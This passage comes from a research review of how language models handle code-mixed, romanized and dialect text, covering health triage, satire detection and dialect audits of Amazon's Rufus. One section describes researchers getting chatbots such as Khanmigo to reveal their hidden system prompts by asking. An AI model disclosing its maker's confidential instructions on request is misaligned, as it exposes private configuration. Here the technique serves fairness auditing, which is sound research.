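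The size of these differences depends partly on the scoring. Park and colleagues required answers in English and scored them by how many words they shared with the reference answer. A correct answer in Korean letters would score zero, and a model is probably more likely to give one when the whole question is in Korean. Winata and colleagues had an LLM judge the answers and found hardly any difference between the two kinds of grammar. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both studies tested, scored 23.7 on the English questions in one and 11.2 in the other, where its "thinking" mode was off. Machine translation may also have made the questions entirely in the other language harder, for example by changing the spelling of names.

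### Language anchoring

Park and colleagues wanted to know why grammar makes a difference, so they looked inside the models. As a model reads a question, each of its layers computes a vector for every token. They averaged the vectors for the words of a question and compared a mixed question with its English and its other-language version. The measure, which they call anchor bias, is

anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version.

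A positive value means the model represents the mixed question more like English, and a negative value means more like the other language. In some models, even unrelated questions can have very similar vectors, so the researchers first corrected each similarity *s* to (*s* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*), where *m* is the average similarity of unrelated questions. For example, if *s* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.8, the corrected similarity is 0.5. The researchers then averaged over the upper half of the layers.

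Questions with English grammar had an average anchor bias of +0.25, and questions with the other language's grammar had −0.32. All ten models showed the same split. The difference remained when the researchers used only questions with roughly equal shares of the two languages, so it did not arise simply because questions with English grammar contain more English words (about 59% of the tokens against 40%). Another check, with the same words in a different order, showed that the languages of the words determine the sign of the bias, and the grammar changes its size.

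When Spanish replaced English, the four models tested again leaned toward whichever language supplied the grammar. Across models and conditions, questions that stayed closer to English lost less accuracy, with a correlation of 0.485. This moderate correlation doesn't by itself show that the lean toward the other language causes the errors.

To test for a cause, they tried pushing the vectors back. Their method, CANVAS, changes nothing in the text or the trained weights. A program marks each token as English or not. The model reads the question once, and CANVAS averages the vectors of the English tokens in the top 30% of its layers. It then measures how far the question leans toward the other language, with a score γ that is negative when it does, and sets a strength

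α = 0.45 − 1.5γ, kept between 0.05 and 0.75.

On a second pass, CANVAS replaces each non-English token's vector with (1 − α) times that vector plus α times the English average. For a question with γ = −0.1, α is 0.6, so each non-English token keeps 40% of its own vector. The model then answers as usual.

Average F1 rose in all 13 models tested, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and in 11 of them the gain was unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gains were mostly on questions that used the other language's grammar, where the models' internal vectors had shifted furthest from English. Pushing the vectors in a random direction helped much less, which suggests that the direction matters. But the method recovers only part of the loss. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which gained most, rose from 15.8 to 17.5 on mixed questions, compared with 21.4 in English. The method also requires access to a model's internal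 vectors, so a business that rents a closed model from another company cannot use it.

Pulling words toward English could simply make a model more likely to answer in English, which raises its test score. The researchers therefore required Qwen3.5-9B to answer in Korean or Spanish while still pulling words toward English. The gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points, about as large as with English answers. CANVAS did not change scores on single-language questions.

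### Artificial and natural mixing

All the results so far rest on mixed text that an LLM generated from instructions. Das and colleagues acknowledge that such text may miss things people do, such as mixing languages within a word. A study of Romanian news, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how often artificial mixing goes wrong. The researchers mixed Romanian with English, German, French and Italian, the languages of countries where many Romanians live.

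Smădu and colleagues used four methods to make mixed-language versions of about 13,900 sentences from satirical and ordinary news. The first replaced a random half of the words with translations, the second translated key phrases, and the third translated a unit of the sentence picked out by a grammar program. In the fourth, Gemma 3 27B wrote the entire mixed sentence. They note that random replacement produces degraded sentences because it often breaks the rule that an inserted piece should make sense by itself. When annotators checked a sample of 715 mixed sentences from all four methods, they kept only 391. A test built from the full, unchecked set of over 600,000 sentences therefore partly measures how models handle badly written text.

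The models had to decide whether each sentence was satire or fact. Older open models had macro-F1 scores (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 37 to 55%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1% without special training, close to GPT-5 mini at 69.5%. After training on the mixed sentences, Gemma scored 77.5% on the full test set but 72.6% on the sentences that people had approved. The same methods produced the training and test sentences, so the 77.5% probably overstates how well the model would handle a real bilingual reader's sentences.

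PingPong, a 2026 benchmark, avoids the problem by using conversations that people wrote. Each conversation has several speakers, who mix Indonesian or Hausa with English, or Javanese or Sundanese with both Indonesian and English. Park and colleagues tested four open models on its five-choice questions, where guessing gets 20% right. The models averaged 22% on the Indonesian-English conversations, 59% on the Hausa-English ones, 39% on those with Javanese and 77% on those with Sundanese. The three-language conversations were not consistently harder than the two-language ones. CANVAS raised the average by 2.6 points for two-language conversations and 1.1 for three-language ones, where its division of words into English and non-English fits less well.

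These scores reflect real use better than scores on artificial questions do, but they cannot show a service gap. People composed the conversations in a mix of Indonesian and English, so there is no single-language version to compare the 22% with. The models might have failed because the speakers switched languages, because the models did not know enough Indonesian, or because the questions were hard. To find out, someone would have to translate the conversations entirely into Indonesian and entirely into English, then test the models again on both versions.

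## Tests on real messages sent to a maternal health service

People who write to a real service leave out vowels, abbreviate and ask half-finished questions, which translators and LLMs rarely imitate. Tests on their messages therefore come closest to what users experience. But users don't normally send the same question in both scripts, so a difference in scores between scripts may come from the questions rather than the spelling. In *Script Gap*, Khullar and colleagues scored real messages first and then ran checks in which only the script changed.

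### The messages and the labels

People sent the messages to a nonprofit in India that advises on pregnancy and newborn care over WhatsApp. The researchers drew 3,153 single messages from about 133,000 conversations: 321 in English, 1,058 in the native scripts of Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali, and 1,774 in the same six languages romanized. Romanized text makes up 83% of the messages in Hindi, 73% in Telugu and 64% in Punjabi, but less than half in the other three.

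Human annotators sorted the messages into three classes. Emergencies describe, or could plausibly describe, a symptom needing urgent care. Non-emergencies include questions about diet, sleep or vaccination dates. The annotators used "insufficient information" for the 2.4% of messages that were too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP patient" (BP is blood pressure).

Eight models then sorted the same messages, using one fixed set of rules and a list of emergency symptoms. They were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, LLaMA-4 Maverick, Qwen3-80B, Mixtral, the small Qwen2.5-7B, and Sarvam-M, which was built for Indian languages.

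### The gap by model and language

The five large general-purpose models reached weighted F1 scores in the high 70s to low 80s. Most did about as well in native script as in English. On romanized messages they scored 1 to 8 points lower than on native script. Sarvam-M lost nearly 7 points, and the other small models generally lost more than the large ones.

Gaps in individual languages are much larger. Khullar and colleagues put the largest at 24 points, for Nepali, where most models lost more than 15. They also mention losses of 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu, which does not quite fit with a maximum of 24. The Nepali gap is also probably partly due to chance, since it is the largest of several dozen and Nepali has the fewest romanized messages.

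An earlier version of the paper included the F1 scores for each language. The table shows how many points each model lost when the messages were romanized.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4 | Qwen3-80B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Punjabi | 4.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Nepali | 9.5 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
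| Kannada | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| Marathi | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |

All thirty gaps favour native script. The ranking of the languages is less certain, because the latest version describes the losses in Marathi as moderate, while here they are among the largest. The latest version also reports a smaller overall gap than the 5 to 12 points in the earlier one.

Hindi stands out for its small gap in every model. It also has by far the most romanized text of any language in web collections such as MADLAD-400.

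The overall gap between romanized and native-script messages is misleading. Hindi is the language that models handle best in Latin letters, and it makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 15% of those in native script, which raises the romanized average. A Kannada speaker who switches to Latin letters probably sees a larger drop in performance than the overall gap suggests.

### Which mistakes become more common

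The kinds of mistakes the models made complicate Khullar and colleagues' claim that the script gap is a safety blind spot. The figures below are averages for Claude, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek, as percentages of the messages in each true class.

| True class | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |
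| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models identify almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts, and 68.1% of them in English. They miss about a third of emergencies however people write. They make the most dangerous mistake, treating an emergency as routine, less often when messages are romanized.

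The models lose accuracy on romanized text mainly when the message is not an emergency. They mislabel 17% of non-emergencies in native script and 33% of romanized ones, and most of the additional errors are messages they label too vague.

The harm depends on what the service does with the label. If a nurse reads every message marked "insufficient information", emergencies in romanized text still get read, but they wait in a queue with questions about diet. If the chatbot asks for more details, a woman with heavy bleeding has to write again before anyone tells her to go to hospital. That happens with 19% of emergencies in romanized text and 12% of those in native script.

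The prompt's wording affects emergency recall far more than the script does. In a trial on 500 messages, recall was 48% with a prompt containing a few labelled examples and 61% with one containing the triage rules and symptom list that the researchers then adopted.

Those rules may also have contributed to the script gap. The insufficient information label includes "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages" and applies when a message is so vague that no symptom can be matched. The rules forbid penalizing informal writing, but only if a symptom can still be matched. A question about diet has no symptom to match, so a model that follows the rules literally has some reason to reject it when the spelling is rough.

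GPT-4o did this with the romanized question about the eighth month of pregnancy. In its explanation, it correctly described the message as a general inquiry, but it called the message too vague and labelled it "insufficient information". It labelled a similar question in Marathi script a non-emergency.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. Claude rejected "Tika kb lgega isko" ("When will this one get the vaccine") but accepted a Hindi question in Devanagari about when children should be vaccinated. The romanized message is vaguer because it leaves out who "this one" is and how old they are.

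To see how explanations for wrong answers differ from those for right ones, the researchers compared the two-word phrases in each:

ratio = (times the phrase occurs in explanations of wrong answers + 1) ÷ (times it occurs in explanations of right answers + 1).

A phrase that occurs 11 times with wrong answers and twice with right ones has a ratio of (11 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 4. The phrases more common with wrong answers included "message vague" and "lacks details" for romanized messages, and medical terms such as "chest indrawing", a sign of serious breathing trouble in infants, for native script. This adds little to the table of mistakes, because a model that has chosen "insufficient information" will naturally justify it by saying that details are missing.

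English words seem to help models classify romanized messages. In the earlier version of the paper, the leading models averaged an F1 score of 80.3 on romanized messages that mixed in English and 70.4 on those that did not. Mixed messages may contain words like "pregnancy" or "fever", which have a standard spelling and often determine the label. The mixed messages may also have been easier for other reasons, since the two groups contain different messages.

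### Is the script the cause?

To hold the content constant, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians had sorted these prompts by urgency. GPT-4o translated each one into all six languages, in native script and in Latin letters, and five models sorted the translations by urgency. Weighted F1 was 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions. Claude's score was about 3 points lower, as it had been on the real messages. The gaps in Hindi and Punjabi shrank, while those in Kannada and Telugu stayed large.

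The researchers take this as confirmation that the gap comes from the script and not from typing errors or different questions. The result does show that a gap remains when the questions are the same and contain no typing errors. But GPT-4o wrote all the test messages, and it may write Kannada less well in Latin letters than in Kannada script, so the romanized messages may have been worse text. Native speakers found many faults in the romanized Kannada and Telugu that newer models wrote for Sharma and colleagues. GPT-4o's tidy spelling could also make the gap look smaller than it is.

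In a second check, GPT-4o converted the real romanized messages into native script or translated them into English, and then GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B sorted them again. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

| Message | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanized, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
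| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting the messages to native script closed the gap for both models. The gap would have persisted if people who type in Latin letters had just asked harder questions. GPT-4o's gap was only 2.6 points, and the margin of error with this many messages is about 3 points, so the result for Qwen, which had lost 7.7 points, is stronger evidence.

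The conversion may also have changed more than the script, because an LLM can complete abbreviations and correct spelling when it rewrites a message. The researchers did not have GPT-4o clean up the native-script messages in the same way. They did translate both kinds into English, which raised the scores of romanized messages and lowered those of native-script ones, so rewriting by GPT-4o does not help every message.

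Unlike GPT-4o, the fixed rules that failed to recover romanized Bangla could not use the rest of a message to work out which word the writer meant. Most of the health messages evidently still contained the information needed to do this.

### Failing to understand and failing to decide

GPT-4o can turn a romanized message into correct Hindi, yet it sorts the original less well. Khullar and colleagues argue that models often understand romanized messages but then choose the wrong label. To test this, they had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning in English as it sorted messages. They divided its errors on romanized text into comprehension failures, where the reasoning misstates the message, and triage failures, where the reasoning restates the message adequately but the label is wrong.

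One HealthBench message describes a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, which physicians classed as an emergency. Given the message in romanized Hindi, Qwen correctly listed the surgery, pain and fever, and noted that infection was a common complication. It then called the case only conditionally urgent, on the grounds that the message lacked detail about severity. Given the native-script version, it called the case an emergency. Even on the messages that the model had interpreted correctly, it still scored 3.8 points lower with romanized text.

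This is reasonable evidence that part of the problem lies in the decision, but the division is not clear-cut. A model's written reasoning does not fully record how it reached its answer. For example, it may guess a romanized word correctly and present the guess as certain. Qwen's word choice was also partly random, so a different label for one pair of messages could be due to chance.

Qwen3-32B's flip rates were also higher for romanized text than for native script, both in the real messages and in HealthBench. The experiment varied the temperature but not the spelling, so it shows that romanized messages are closer to the boundary between two labels. It does not test the paper's conclusion that small spelling differences can change the outcome. For the real messages, the researchers also left out the "insufficient information" class, where most of the extra mistakes occur.

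The four leading models also agreed with one another less often on romanized messages, all giving the same label to 56.8% of them, compared with 66.5% of native-script messages.

The earlier version of the paper reports a third sign of uncertainty, entropy, which measures in bits how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Entropy per token was 3.6 bits in native script and 5.6 in romanized text for GPT-OSS-20B, and 1.7 and 4.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. But English text also had higher entropy than native script, at 4.9 bits for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.7 for Qwen2.5-14B, even though models sort English messages well. Entropy per token is hard to compare between scripts because a model that splits a word into many tokens can easily guess the later ones.

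### Sending only the doubtful messages through again

Khullar and colleagues propose a remedy called uncertainty-based selective routing. The model sorts every message once, and only messages whose first result seems uncertain go through a second pass. A service therefore spends no extra time or money on the many romanized messages that the model already handles well.

Converting every romanized message raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 by 4.2 points and Qwen3-80B's by 7.5, which suggests how much there is to gain. The agreement figures give a rough idea of how many messages a selective method might pick out. If any disagreement among the four leading models counted as uncertainty, 43% of romanized messages and 34% of native-script ones would be processed again. However, running four models on every message would probably cost more than converting them all.

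This kind of method can correct only the mistakes a model makes with low confidence. If the model labels an emergency as routine with high confidence, the message never reaches the second pass.

### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues warn that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at this one nonprofit. The estimate multiplies the number of people the nonprofit has reached by the share of romanized messages and the average gap:

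41 million × 56% × 8.6% = 1.97 million.

The 41 million are all the caregivers and patients the nonprofit's programs have reached in nine Indian states since 2014. The formula assumes that each of them sends exactly one message and that an LLM sorts it, but many may never have written to the service, and others write often. Applied to the 133,000 conversations in the study, the same formula gives about 6,400 errors.

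The 56% comes from the stratified sample, so it may not match the share among everyone who writes to the service. If most users write in Hindi, the true share is higher, but the gap is probably smaller.

The 8.6% is the least reliable of the three numbers. It is a difference in F1 scores used as an error rate, and it is larger than the 1 to 8 points that the five best models lost. Using GPT-4o's gap of 2.6 points instead lowers the estimate from 2 million errors to about 600,000. Most of these errors would be routine questions that the model classifies as too vague, which is less serious than what readers are likely to imagine when they see "2 million errors" in a maternal health service.

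### Other health services

Messages sent to a different Indian service pose problems that changing the script would not solve. *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, S et al., 2026) uses 4,161 questions from a chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health nonprofit, piloted with 488 women in informal settlements in Mumbai. About 62% of the questions are Hindi in Latin letters with some English loanwords, and 38% mix the two languages more fully. Annotators sorted the questions into 8 topics and 40 subtopics.

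GPT-5 did best. It chose the right topic for 88.6% of questions and, when the topic was right, the right subtopic 77.1% of the time, so it got both right for 68.3% of questions. GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, got both right for 67.5%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the newer generation brought almost no improvement on this task. Sarvam-M came third with 64.7%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it had trailed the leading models by 10 to 15 points in the maternal health triage.

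Many of the mistakes involve expressions with a local meaning. *Safaiya* literally means "cleaning", but in "Safaiya kaise karwate hain?" it means abortion. Of six models that Dey and colleagues examined closely, only GPT-5 and Claude interpreted it correctly. Others treated the question as one about hygiene. *Bacha rukna* means to conceive, but several models read it literally as stopping a pregnancy. They therefore classified a question from a couple who had been trying to conceive for a year as being about contraception. None of the six correctly classified a question about a "test tube" procedure, meaning in-vitro fertilization. The models would have made the same mistakes if the women had typed in Devanagari.

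The study has no matching questions in standard Hindi or English, so the 68% score doesn't measure a service gap. The score may also somewhat understate the models' ability, because they saw only the names of the 40 subtopics while the annotators worked from a detailed guide, and because some questions fit two categories. But the researchers also removed greetings and questions of fewer than three words, which are among the hardest for a real chatbot to handle.

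Emergencies pose a different difficulty, because a few hundred real messages may contain hardly any. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India that answers in English, Hindi and Assamese. Its safety rules flagged only four of 781 real questions as emergencies. Experts agreed with all four, but so few cases give almost no evidence of how many emergencies the assistant would miss.

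The team therefore had experts write 150 patient profiles, turned them into messages, and tested the assistant on 150 messages in each language. In each set, 90 needed urgent or same-day care. The assistant recognized 91.1% of these in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. The difference between English and Assamese is five messages out of 90, too few to be sure of a gap. But the assistant gave some warning in all 45 of the most urgent English cases, and missed one in Hindi and three in Assamese. These results are grouped by language, so they can't show the effect of script. Recall is much higher than in *Script Gap*, but messages built from a profile probably describe symptoms more clearly than worried people do.

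Jha and colleagues also found a service gap unrelated to how accurately a model interprets messages. When the assistant detected an emergency, it sent a fixed message written by experts. At first these messages existed only in English, so the women who most needed to understand the reply could get it in a language they had not written in.

For the real questions, the team searched its medical guidelines using either the original message or an English translation. An LLM judge rated answers slightly more correct when the search used the original message, at 1.60 against 1.65 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Khullar and colleagues also saw small losses when they translated native-script messages into English.

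In a live trial that began in February 2026, the nonprofit's partners randomly assigned about 30,000 users to either the new assistant, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or the existing intent-based system. About one in five people in each group sent a message. Over 14 days, people with the new assistant sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages, compared with 0.73 for those with the old system. They were also more likely to come back on another day. The researchers caution that more messages do not prove better knowledge or health, and that some people may have written again because the first answer missed the point.

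## Audits of chatbots from the outside

Khullar and colleagues had real messages from a nonprofit and could run them through models of their choice. People who suspect that a company's chatbot serves them badly usually have neither advantage. They can't see its instructions or logs, and they may not know which model it runs on. But they can still audit it by typing messages and reading the replies. An audit is an independent test of a particular system against a stated expectation, in this case that the chatbot works equally well in every variety of language its users write.

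### Two studies from 2024

The best-known outside tests of dialect examined language models rather than finished products. In one of them, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique, a 1960s method in which people rate recordings of a speaker saying the same phrase in different accents. Their 2024 version for language models is called matched guise probing. They showed five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, then asked about the writer. One question, quoted in UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, was "How would you describe someone who says this?" The models linked African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime.

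In the other study, *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked at the replies people get. They point out that only 15% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Scottish English, and had native speakers of each variety judge the replies. Replies to the eight non-standard varieties contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension than replies to standard American and British English.

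GPT-4, the newest model in either study, came out in 2023, so the results are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The study designs are still more relevant than the results, as is a dispute about the tweets.

### What the paired tweets also change

Hofmann and colleagues used a collection of tweets that an earlier project had classified, based on vocabulary and location, as almost certainly African American English. The collection's creators paid crowdworkers to write a Standard American English version of each tweet. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the two versions differ in more than dialect.

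The instructions told workers to replace abbreviations such as "lol", correct punctuation and delete emoticons, which makes text more formal in any dialect. Some workers also expanded contractions, changing "that's funny" to "that is funny". Others removed swear words despite instructions to keep them. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original tweet than in its standard version in over 10% of pairs. Earlier research found that toxic prompts tend to draw toxic replies, so a model may judge the writer of the original more harshly because of the swearing.

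Formality and swearing, as well as dialect, could have contributed to the harsher judgments, but the objection does not establish how much of the effect they explain. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the tweets with others from the same archive that the earlier project did not classify as African American English. Those would be closer in formality but would no longer match in meaning.

Researchers still use the paired tweets. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated them for 12 stereotypical traits, either one tweet at a time or with both versions together. The models showed more bias when they saw both versions. A difference in formality is also easier to notice side by side, so the objection applies to this result too.

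Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji instead wrote 260 groups of new sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Ten open models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated the varieties with different stereotypes. Including both a standard and a non-standard Nigerian variety helps to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige. Orji says that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same, but that holds only if the four versions are also equally formal, which the paired tweets were not.

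Even with perfectly matched pairs, a test may use tasks that customers would never give the product. Hofmann and colleagues asked models to choose between life in prison and the death penalty for the writer of a tweet. The answers reveal a prejudice in the model, but they don't show whether customers get worse help from, for example, a shopping assistant.

### Five steps for testing a finished product

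Harvey and colleagues designed an audit that measures the help itself. It needs no access beyond what an ordinary user has, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to send it messages, either through the product or through a copy of it.
2. Collect realistic prompts, ideally from its users.
3. Rewrite the prompts in the dialects of interest, and vary other things that real users vary, such as typos.
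4. Send the prompts, and define what counts as a good reply.
5. Compare the quality of the replies across dialects.

The standard for good service depends on the product. Refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping assistant, but Khan Academy wants its tutor, Khanmigo, to lead students to the answer without giving it away.

They tried the method on Rufus, a shopping assistant that had been available to all US users of Amazon's app and website since September 2024. Rufus ran on Amazon's own language model and drew on product pages and customer reviews, so earlier tests of GPT-4 revealed little about it. The researchers typed every prompt into the mobile app by hand, from a new account, and cleared the chat history each time. Rufus consistently gave the same reply to a repeated prompt, so they entered each prompt only once.

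The researchers based their prompts on 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. Some were general ("Compare OLED and QLED TVs"), and others concerned a particular product ("Is this jacket machine washable?") or an earlier order. A chatbot probably handles its company's sample questions well, so failures on reworded versions are hard to excuse.

Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions using grammar rules for other English dialects. The rules come from eWAVE, an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 dialects. Multi-VALUE applies each feature with a probability based on how common it is: always if the dialect requires it, 60% of the time if it is neither rare nor pervasive, and 30% of the time if it is rare. The same question can therefore come out differently on a second run.

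Harvey and colleagues chose Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the original as a sixth variety. They then made each version progressively less formal by putting it in lower case, removing the punctuation and finally adding typos. With the unaltered version, that makes four levels of formality, and

30 questions × 6 varieties × 4 levels = 720 prompts.

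The researchers labelled every reply by hand for two kinds of failure. A reply was unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information, much like an intent classifier's fallback, and incorrect if it contained false information. A correct reply to a question about a particular product had to point to relevant text on the product page, and a correct reply to a question about an order had to link to the customer's orders. These rules are mechanical, so labellers who can see a question's dialect have little room to be swayed by it.

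### How Rufus did

Rufus gave more low-quality replies to dialect prompts than to Standard American English ones. It was significantly more often unsure when replying to Indian and Singaporean English, and significantly more often incorrect when replying to African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues used paired t-tests, which compare each prompt with its counterpart, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

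Typos made Rufus's replies worse, especially in non-standard dialects. When a typo turned "OLED" into "Olde", Rufus explained that Olde TVs "are known for their vintage aesthetic". Singaporean English prompts with typos drew significantly more incorrect replies than standard English prompts with typos. A test that adds only dialect or only typos would therefore underestimate the problems faced by people who type quickly in dialect.

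These results come from a small sample, because the 120 prompts for each variety are based on the same 30 questions. If Rufus handles a question badly in lower case, it will probably handle it badly without punctuation too. Any test that treats the 120 prompts as independent makes the differences look more certain than they are.

The clearest finding concerns the zero copula, the omission of a form of "to be". The atlas lists it as common in African American and Singaporean English but not in the other varieties in the audit. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108, or 6%. For otherwise identical questions without it, such as "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 25 times out of 36, or 69%. Instead of answering, it searched for other products and gave the shopper links to them.

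The 36 prompts probably come from about nine sentences at four levels of formality, so 69% is a rough figure. Even so, chance can't explain a rate more than twelve times as high. If all 36 prompts were in African American or Singaporean English, the 25 failures account for about 10 points of the combined error rate on those two varieties' 240 prompts. They can't explain the errors on Indian English, which keeps the verb.

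This kind of result is also more useful to a company than a gap between average scores, because it shows what to fix. Harvey and colleagues expect that service for people who write this way would improve dramatically if Amazon trained Rufus to handle the missing verb. Such messages are hard to find automatically. In *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how chatbots reply to dialect, a rule-based dialect detector found only 23% of missing forms of "to be". A company that searched its logs with such a program would miss about three-quarters of the affected messages.

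### Testing a copy

Typing 720 questions into a phone is slow, so an auditor can instead build a copy of the chatbot by giving its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its maker, to a model that a program can query. Some chatbots reveal these instructions when asked. In October 2024, Harvey and colleagues got a realistic-looking system prompt from Khanmigo this way.

The researchers advise against testing a copy of a chatbot unless the auditor knows both its underlying model and its system prompt. Rufus used Amazon's own model and a private prompt, but they copied it anyway to show how the method works. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, though they couldn't verify that it was real. Automation let them run 1,620 prompts, including several versions of each question produced with Multi-VALUE.

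The copy of Rufus had no access to product pages, so the researchers could check only whether it was unsure. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus matched on this more than 90% of the time. Like Rufus, the copy was unsure more often when prompts were in non-standard dialects.

Agreement of 90% is less impressive than it sounds if unsure replies are rare. Suppose each system is unsure about 5% of prompts, chosen at random and independently of the other. They would still agree on

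0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of prompts.

Cohen's kappa would be more informative. The copy also lacked product pages, so it couldn't have revealed the most serious failure, the one with the missing verb. Harvey and colleagues recommend checking any copy against a small manual test of the real product.

A similar doubt applies to tests through an API, the connection that lets a program send messages to a company's model. *Answering in the User's Variety* tested five deployed chatbots this way, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), these scores do not reliably predict what people get in the chat window. That paper also cites work in which a bare model and real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions gave different answers to the same prompt, because the chatbots personalize their replies.

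### Rules in place of speakers

Multi-VALUE lets a small team test five dialects without recruiting anyone, but no dialect speaker wrote the prompts. It changes grammar and some spellings that reflect pronunciation, but not vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues therefore say their results are evidence of bias against text in African American or Singaporean English, not against Black Americans or Singaporeans.

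The rules also change sentences much more for some dialects than for others. eWAVE lists 76 features that are at least rare in Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, but only 32 for Chicano English, one of them pervasive. Many Chicano prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the researchers discarded them and ran the program again. Because Rufus often received the standard sentence, the lack of a significant gap for Chicano English is weak evidence of equal service. Singaporean English produced the most consistent gap, but it is the only one of the five dialects whose rewritten sentences native speakers had not checked when Multi-VALUE was built.

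The number of dialect features in a sentence matters for any such test. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that dialect rewriting lowered scores on all three of its benchmarks for AI agents that search and act on email. The researchers applied the features at the highest density on record, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. Few people write that way in every message, so the reported drop is better read as an upper limit than as the typical effect.

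Harvey and colleagues call an audit with real speakers the gold standard. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had people in the United States use an AI agent for retail tasks, suggests what one might find. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, with little variation by age. Speakers of African American English did worse than Standard American English speakers of the same age, by nearly 12 percentage points among people aged 35–54 and 19 points among those 55 and over.

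Because the comparison is between people, it also reflects any differences in how patiently they explained themselves or how used they were to chatbots. It comes closer to measuring the service people actually receive, but it can't identify the cause of any differences. The missing verb in the Rufus prompts is a fixable cause, but nobody knows how many real shoppers leave it out when typing to a chatbot.

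Both kinds of test would be feasible on a shopping assistant. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which did not study dialect, used a browser plugin to record real shoppers' sessions with Rufus. The same setup with speakers of several dialects would show whether the rule-made prompts gave accurate results.

### A product that keeps changing

Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" on 13 May 2026. The company says it has made more than 50 technical upgrades since Rufus launched. The assistant now chooses among several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom one. The failure with the missing verb may have since disappeared, but no published test seems to have repeated the dialect audit on Rufus or its successor.

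The question has become more important since then, because people who never chose to use a chatbot can now get a wrong answer from one. Customers used to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant appears by default in Amazon's search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The assistant keeps many of Rufus's capabilities in the background, according to eWeek's *Amazon Debuts ‘Alexa for Shopping’ with Price Tracking, Product Comparisons* (2026), so the old result may still partly apply. Anyone with the app could do a rough check by asking a few dozen product questions with and without "is".

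Outsiders have tested the assistant on other matters. In August 2026, a Columbia report questioned how Amazon's and Walmart's assistants handle claims that a product is "Made in USA", and Amazon disputed its conclusions (News 12, *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools*, 2026). The next month, US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the two companies (Sunil, *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products*, 2026). An audit can therefore lead to political pressure, but Harvey and colleagues note that it does not oblige a chatbot's owner to respond.

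### Writing in a dialect and stating an identity

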